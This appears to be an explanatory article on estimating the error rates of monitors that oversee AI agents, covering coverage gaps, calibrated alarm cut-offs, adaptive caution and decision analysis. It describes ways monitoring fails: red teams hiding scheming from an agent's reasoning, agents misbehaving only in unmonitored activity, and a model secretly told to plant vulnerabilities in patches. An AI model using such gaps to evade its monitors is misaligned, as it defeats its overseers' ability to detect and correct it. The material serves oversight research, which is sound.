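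The opposite error is harder to notice, because a well-hidden case that both the reviewers and the monitor overlook counts as a harmless session that the monitor correctly left alone. *Misalignment classifiers* argues that the labels are least clear exactly where monitors fail. Success is easy to verify in a test where the agent has to complete a forbidden side task, but there is no such check for whether an agent misbehaved intentionally. When a red team removes all scheming from the agent's reasoning to get past the monitor, human judges may no longer agree that the agent misbehaved on purpose.

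Finally, error rates can change after deployment. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, lists tracking such drift as one reason to keep measuring AI systems in use. Suppose a company starts using its agent to test the company's own defences, and the strict monitor flags all of this permitted work. If these tests make up 2% of harmless sessions, the false positive rate rises from 0.08% to about 2.1%. The odds that an alarm is real fall from even to about 1 to 26, so suspension is no longer justified.

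### What the polygraph panel found

The National Research Council found several of these biases when it reviewed polygraph research. The 52 sets of laboratory results it examined had a median of only 48 people each. At a false positive rate of about 10%, the share of liars caught ranged from 43% to 100%, and the panel thought chance could not account for all the variation. It found little explanation in the type of test, the quality of the study or other features.

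The panel expected polygraphs to be less accurate in practice than in these studies, partly because medical tests usually are. Researchers first try a medical test on people who clearly have the disease or clearly don't, with expert technicians and fresh chemicals. Doctors then use it on patients who have milder disease, or who have other illnesses or take drugs that may interfere with the test. Laboratory polygraph studies also take place under favourable conditions. Subjects take the test soon after committing a staged offence, and their examiners typically have better equipment and training than examiners in the field.

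Seven polygraph studies of real investigations had a median AUC of 0.89, slightly above the laboratory median of 0.86. The field figure may be too high, because these studies could include only cases where somebody had established the truth, often through a confession. An examiner who thinks a suspect failed may press for a confession, which then confirms the test result. Examiners also usually know something about the case beforehand, and their expectations can influence how they conduct the test.

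In three US Defense Department studies of screening, examiners questioned honest people who failed the test, to look for an innocent explanation, and in some cases then removed them from the study. Nobody did the same for the liars who failed. This lowered the measured false positive rate without improving the test. An AI developer would make the same mistake by rereading every false alarm and dropping the ones that seem "ambiguous", while keeping every correct alarm.

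The panel thought some differences between the laboratory and the field might favour the field. Liars with more to lose might react more strongly and be easier to catch, but honest people who fear a false accusation might react more strongly too. The panel found no good evidence on which effect is larger.

### Activity that nobody monitors

A monitor can't catch misbehaviour in a session it never scores. Coverage is the share of activity that the monitor checks, and if misbehaviour is equally common everywhere:

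real detection rate = coverage × detection rate in monitored activity

In the summer of 2026, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. One of their main aims was to estimate the share of agent activity that OpenAI monitors (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that between 75% and 94% of the agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. For OpenAI's internal Codex coding agents, the figure was 99.2%. Reinforcement learning runs had no coverage when the review began.

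The monitor also skipped events in which an agent condensed its memory to make room for more work, which left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored from May to July. If 99.2% of Codex traffic was eligible throughout that period, actual coverage was about 89%. OpenAI's staff had noticed the gap before the review and fixed it during it.

With 75% coverage, the strict monitor's 80% detection rate falls to 60% overall. Raising coverage to 94% would increase overall detection to 75%, while improving the monitor until it caught 90% of the cases it covers would increase it only to 67.5%. The formula overestimates detection if the unmonitored activity is riskier than the rest, or if an agent knows which activity is unmonitored and misbehaves only there.

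### Guaranteeing an error rate

Some methods choose a cut-off in a way that guarantees an error rate instead of just estimating one. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* tests a simple version on monitors that score a model's answer while the model is still writing it. A low score means that the answer looks unsafe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the cut-off. To limit false alarms, developers proceed as follows:

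1. Collect n safe answers of the kind the monitor will see in use, and record their scores at every step.
2. For each possible cut-off, work out the share R of these answers that would raise an alarm.
3. Choose the highest cut-off for which n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) is no more than the target.

With 100 safe answers and a target of 5%, the rule allows 4 false alarms. This keeps the false positive rate within the target on average, but an unlucky set of 100 could still produce too high a cut-off. A stricter version requires an upper confidence limit on the false positive rate to meet the target. At 95% confidence, an exact calculation allows only 1 false alarm in 100. For a target of 1 in 10,000, the average version needs at least 9,999 safe answers and the stricter one about 30,000, as in the calculation for a test without false alarms.

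In the experiments, both versions kept false alarms within the set limits. The stricter version generally caught fewer unsafe answers, but the quality of the score mattered more than the choice of version. On math problems, with the false-alarm limit set near 30%, a separate model that checked each step caught over 90% of the wrong answers. Using the confidence of the model that wrote the answers takes no extra computation, but it caught only about half.

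The guarantee depends on future cases resembling the calibration cases. That assumption is reasonable for false alarms on ordinary work, as long as the work stays the same. The method can also limit missed cases, but developers then need labelled examples of real misbehaviour from actual use, and they have none for deliberate sabotage.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid this assumption by adjusting the system as results come in. At each step, an agent proposes several actions, one of which is a safe fallback such as doing nothing. Several overseers, which can be weaker models, rate every action. The system then picks the action with the highest value of:

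usefulness − λ × (total difference between the overseers' ratings of this action and of the fallback)

A larger λ makes the system more cautious. After each action, the system learns whether it did harm and updates λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (harm − target)

Here harm is 1 or 0, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5% and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful one, and λ stays level when 1 action in 20 is harmful. If harm is more common, λ keeps rising until the system uses the fallback every time.

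Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, and half the time it was secretly instructed to plant a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten instances of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 served as overseers. The fallback was the least thorough patch.

| | Chosen patches with a planted vulnerability | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |
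| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Always the fallback | 0.0% | 12.0% |

The system met the 5% target, but solved only half as many problems as the unrestricted agent and not many more than the fallback alone. In a text-based game with ethical choices, by contrast, the agent scored about as well as it did without any restriction, while violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% against a target of 15%.

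The method needs someone to find out afterwards whether each action did harm. Overman and Bayati show that it tolerates short delays and random errors in this feedback. Undiscovered harm is a bigger problem. If the company discovers only 31% of harmful actions, the method could hold discovered harmful actions at 5% of all actions while about 16% are actually harmful. They also say it is less suitable for very rare catastrophes, since it controls a long-run average and becomes stricter only after harm has occurred.

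### Deciding with uncertain error rates

Suppose the company is considering a new monitor that would suspend agents automatically. Out of 100,000 sessions a day, 100 are real cases. A correct suspension saves 500 hours and a mistaken one loses 25. The monitor's false positive rate on the company's own traffic is 0.4%, so mistaken suspensions would lose about 10,000 hours a day.

The detection rate is less certain. The monitor caught 60% of staged cases, but it may have learned to recognize signs of staging, in which case it would catch only 5% of real ones. The company considers the two possibilities equally likely. These are the gains in hours per day:

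| | Monitor catches 60% | Monitor catches 5% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend on every alarm | 20,000 | −7,500 | 6,250 |
| Never suspend | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn the true rate, then decide | 20,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

A company that maximizes expected value would suspend, because the possible detection rates average 32.5% and suspension breaks even at 20%. Only the average matters for this decision, since the gain rises in proportion to the detection rate.

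A worst-case rule compares the lowest figure in each row, which leads to never suspending. It leaves out the 20,000 hours a day that the company may be giving up, and it would reject almost any monitor if people were allowed to assume a low enough detection rate. A variant called minimax regret compares how much each choice could lose relative to the best choice in hindsight. Suspending could lose 7,500 hours and never suspending could lose 20,000, so this rule leads to suspending.

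Caution makes more sense when a company wants to use a monitor to justify removing another safeguard. If the monitor that caught 27 of 30 cases is to replace human approval of an agent's commands, the company should plan for it to miss 27% of real cases, not 10%. The company has a further reason to plan for a low detection rate if the agent can choose the kind of misbehaviour the monitor misses most often.

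The company can also do more testing. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding. In the table it is 10,000 − 6,250, or 3,750 hours for each day the company uses the monitor. Suppose a red team can produce 30 realistic cases in 20 hours each, or 600 hours in total. The monitor should catch about 18 of them if its true detection rate is 60%, and one or two if it is 5%. If the company suspends agents only when the monitor catches at least 7, its chance of choosing wrongly is below 1 in 1,000 at either rate. The expected gain exceeds the 600 hours of work within a day, and the company can suspend agents while it waits for the result.

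Thirty cases are enough here because the monitor would catch very different numbers of them under the two possibilities. They would be useless if they showed the same signs of being staged as the original test, because the monitor would then catch about 18 whichever possibility was true. More testing is also pointless when no plausible result would change the decision, as with estimating the example monitor's error rates more precisely before a second look.

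### What an evaluator could ask for

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organization GovAI, finds that outsiders can't yet judge how well AI companies' internal monitoring works. Only Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have published anything about monitoring that reviews agents' actions afterwards. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer after later filtering. OpenAI compares its monitor's alarms with the incidents its employees report, which GovAI also considers insufficient.

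GovAI recommends that companies publish their coverage for each type of use, the share of staged attacks that reach a human, the share of those that the human escalates, and the delay between an attack and its detection. It also recommends that the staged attacks resemble real ones, since the other figures depend on that. An evaluator needs all of these because the rates at each stage multiply. If coverage is 90%, the monitor flags 80% of attacks, later filters keep 90% of those, and reviewers recognize 70% of what they see, then the company catches about 45% of attacks.

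An evaluator could also ask how many cases each percentage is based on, how many different tasks those cases cover, and whether the developers fixed the cut-off before the test. To detect verification bias, the evaluator could have experts read a random sample of sessions that raised no alarm. The company should repeat the main tests whenever it changes the model or gives the agent a new kind of work.

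How accurately a company must know its monitor's error rates depends on what it will do with the alarms. The stakes are high when it relies on monitoring to continue training a powerful model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes a full safety case, a comprehensive evidence-based argument like those used in aviation, as a goal to work towards.

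Publishing some of this evidence, particularly details of what the monitor doesn't cover, could help an agent avoid the monitor. The company can show those details privately to outside evaluators. Rein and Kaufman's review produced a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff, and the public received a shorter account.
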